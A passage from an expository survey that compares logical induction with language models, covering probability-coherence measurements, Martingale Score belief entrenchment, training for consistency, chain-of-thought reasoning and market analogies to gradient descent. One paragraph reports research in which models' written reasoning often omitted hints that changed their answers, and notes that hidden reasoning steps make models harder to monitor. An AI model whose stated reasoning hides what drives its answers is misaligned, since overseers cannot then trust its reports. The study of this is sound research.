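Potash asked for the overall probability and each of the other probabilities in separate conversations, then compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the one implied by its other answers. The table gives the difference in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Near a probability of 0.5, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some questions in three ways to separate lasting incoherence from sensitivity to wording.

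| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap because Potash calculated it on a smaller set of questions and with a method that gives large errors more weight. The estimates are uncertain, and the data rule out a persistent gap of zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but most of GLM's comes from variation between wordings, which averaging several answers would reduce, while much of Gemini's would remain no matter how many answers were averaged.

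All the models were nearly exact on the simpler questions that stated every probability. When a claim had several linked parts, the prompt still gave all the numbers, but Haiku's average gap rose to 0.38, while GPT's was 0.01. So some current models are nearly coherent on short calculations, but others become less coherent as the calculation gets more complicated.

### Changes of mind that an observer can predict

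A coherent reasoner should not expect its probability for a claim to rise or fall on average, because if it did, it could make the change at once. Mathematicians call a sequence with no expected change a martingale. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models behave this way as they reason. During most of this reasoning the model receives no outside evidence, so any change in its probability comes from thought alone, as when a logical inductor reconsiders a sentence.

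Another model reads each stage of the written reasoning and rates how strongly it supports a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $b$ is the rating before a step and $\Delta b$ is the change after it, He and colleagues fit the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \text{error}$$

to many questions and call the slope $\beta_1$ the Martingale Score. It should be close to 0. A positive score means that strong support tends to get stronger than weak support does, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

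They tested six models with three kinds of instructions on forecasting questions, debates about values, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations that used written reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for debates about values. At a score of 0.103, the gap between two claims initially rated 0.3 and 0.8 grows by about 0.05 after one step. If market prices regularly moved like this, a trader could profit by buying shares in highly priced claims and selling them later.

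On the forecasting questions, models with stronger entrenchment made less accurate predictions. But the three combinations with negative scores are odd, because all three involved decisions about papers with instructions to stick to the initial opinion, which should have made entrenchment worse. The models are also old, and He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

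*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) raises another concern, that noisy ratings bias the score. If a model's real level of support stays at 0.5 but the rater records 0.6 before a step, the next rating will probably be nearer 0.5, so support seems to have fallen. Independent errors of this kind push the score down, so they can't explain the positive scores and may hide some entrenchment.

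*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale condition to a model's successive answers to a question. If the condition holds, the model's probabilities converge. A logical inductor's prices also converge, but they do so because traders would exploit them if they kept swinging. Nothing similar constrains a language model while it reasons, and results from He and colleagues suggest that the changes in its probabilities are often predictable.

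### Training networks to respect consequences

One response to these failures is to train a network on the consequences it misses. In 2024 Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues proposed deductive closure training, which starts from a set of statements and has the model write further statements that follow from or contradict them. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a program uses these estimates to select a consistent set. The developers then train the model on that set.

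Training a model on consequences it has inferred moves some implicit knowledge into what it can state. Such training cannot close the model's knowledge under entailment, because each new statement has further consequences and every training run has to stop. The model is also used to determine what follows from what, so its mistakes can end up in the training data. A deductive process, by contrast, outputs only sentences with proofs.

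Paleka and colleagues tried correcting a forecaster's answers without retraining it. Their program asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions, finds the consistent probabilities nearest to its answers, and returns the corrected answer. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording, and 0.7 to a rewording of that. Averaging each answer with the next gives about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the first rewording, so the answers still disagree. Repeating the correction helps, but each round needs more calls to the model. Correcting for one consistency rule made the forecasts follow that rule more closely, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules.

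Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed betting profit as a training penalty. This penalty can be computed without knowing what happened, and it covers a set of related answers at once. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes Dutch books as a training objective. Such a penalty would resemble the pressure that traders put on a logical inductor, but only for the events in the training questions. A model could avoid the penalty with coherent but useless forecasts, so training would also have to reward accuracy.

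### Written reasoning as a series of inferences

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. This looks much like the logics in which each inference is a step that uses resources. The model writes an intermediate conclusion, which then becomes part of the text it can use, and a token limit acts as the resource budget.

The text a network writes before its answer also gives it more computing time. Without that text, a network of fixed depth performs the same number of layers of computation before it begins its answer, however hard the question. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions about design and precision, transformers that can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. The proof does not show that training will find the weights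 needed to solve them.

Written reasoning helps most clearly when a model has to combine facts it can already recall, as with the pairs of invented facts. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that writing out reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model can recall a fact it learned only in the other direction. A model could still search for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by listing actors and recalling each one's mother, but it would find him only if he was on the list.

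In logics that track the resources used by each inference step, further steps can add conclusions but never make the agent's knowledge less coherent. Potash found no consistent relation between how long language models reasoned and how coherent their answers were. The two most coherent models wrote 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote about 16,900 and ranked third in coherence. Because the models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that led to longer reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent.

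What a model considers may affect its coherence more than how long it reasons. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of all 14 events in a single prompt, almost all its incoherence disappeared. Giving it a procedure for each separate forecast, which began by counting how often past returns fell in each range, made its answers considerably less coherent. Nothing in particular prompts an agent to compare its answers when it reasons about one question at a time.

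The written steps may also not be the ones that produce the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 per cent. These are older models, but the Redwood Research results show that newer ones can do some steps without writing them down. Levine notes that this ability is growing and makes models harder to monitor.

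Some newer designs reason mainly through internal states instead of words. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason in several steps, describes training such systems to imitate written reasoning. It lists as an open question whether the systems learn to carry out the steps or find statistical shortcuts to the same answers. This question can't arise in Solaki's logic, because applying a rule changes the agent's knowledge by definition. To answer it for a language model, researchers would have to alter the written steps and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

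### Markets and gradient descent

Logical induction gets its probabilities from a market of traders, much as a neural network gets its answers from many simple units trained together. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) try to make this likeness precise in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*. In their simplest market, agents bid for the right to act on the current state of a task. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, changes the state, collects any reward and sells to the next bidder. Agents that improve the state can sell it for more than they paid, so they grow richer and can win more auctions.

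Such a market can perform the same calculation as an ordinary layered network. Each layer becomes an agent that transforms the previous layer's output. The market matches a particular network when only the agents whose weights match those of its layers are given money. This construction starts from an existing network, so it doesn't show that a market would find the right weights, or that the network's training involved anything like trade.

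A closer parallel is that prices and corrections to a network are both worked out backwards, starting from the final output. Suppose an agent makes steel from ore, steel sells for 3 dollars a unit, and one more unit of ore would yield two more units of steel. The agent should offer up to 6 dollars for that ore. A mining company can then use this price to work out what its equipment is worth. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, uses the same arithmetic, which is the chain rule of calculus. If a small increase in one neuron's output raises the next neuron's output by twice as much, and that second increase reduces the network's error by three times its own size, then the first increase reduces the error by six times its own size.

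The parallel holds only when the market is in equilibrium, with stable prices and a fixed pattern of trade. Outside equilibrium, the two systems learn differently. The market in the paper moves money between agents whose behaviour is fixed, while gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the error. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say that listing agents and waiting for good ones to get rich is inefficient by comparison. They also acknowledge that nobody has established when their markets converge or find good solutions.

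The guarantees of logical induction depend on features that ordinary neural network training lacks. The algorithm eventually gives money to every efficiently computable trader, and each day it searches for prices at which the traders' combined trades can gain almost nothing. Gradient descent starts from one set of weights and makes small changes to it. If a simple strategy could make money from the network's mistakes, training is not guaranteed to find it.

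### Conditions that the theorems need

Theorems about logical inductors apply only to systems that meet their conditions, and present language models fail several. The main condition is that no efficient trader can exploit the model's probabilities when they are treated as prices. Suppose a model with fixed weights always gives a certain proved theorem a probability of 0.98 in response to the same prompt. A trader who buys one share at that price every day makes two cents each time, so the total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor has to stop making this loss, even though it is only two cents a day.

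Retraining a language model regularly would not be enough in itself to make it satisfy the logical induction criterion. A model that reads and writes a polynomial amount of text runs in polynomial time, and no logical inductor for Peano arithmetic can run that fast. The model therefore fails the criterion however well its developers train it. This is not a special weakness of language models, because the criterion is too demanding for any practical system.

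The results about what an inductor learns also assume consistent axioms and a deductive process that eventually outputs every theorem. A language model learns from text that contains errors and contradictions, and most of its training does not indicate which claims have proofs. The theorems on calibration and on patterns in sequences of sentences therefore guarantee nothing about a model's stated confidence. Even a system that satisfied the criterion could assign poor probabilities for an arbitrarily long finite period, so no finite experiment can show whether a system is a logical inductor.

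The difference between a checked proof and a confident claim also matters when language models do mathematics. Levine reports that AI systems now take part in mathematical discovery, often with formal proofs that a computer can check. Suppose a model writes 100 papers, and the program Lean can check the proofs in 60 of them. A deductive process could publish those 60 results if the formal statements mean what the papers claim. The other results may well be true, but a reader can only assign them a probability until someone checks the arguments. To do that sensibly, the reader would need to know how often the model's unchecked proofs turn out to be correct.
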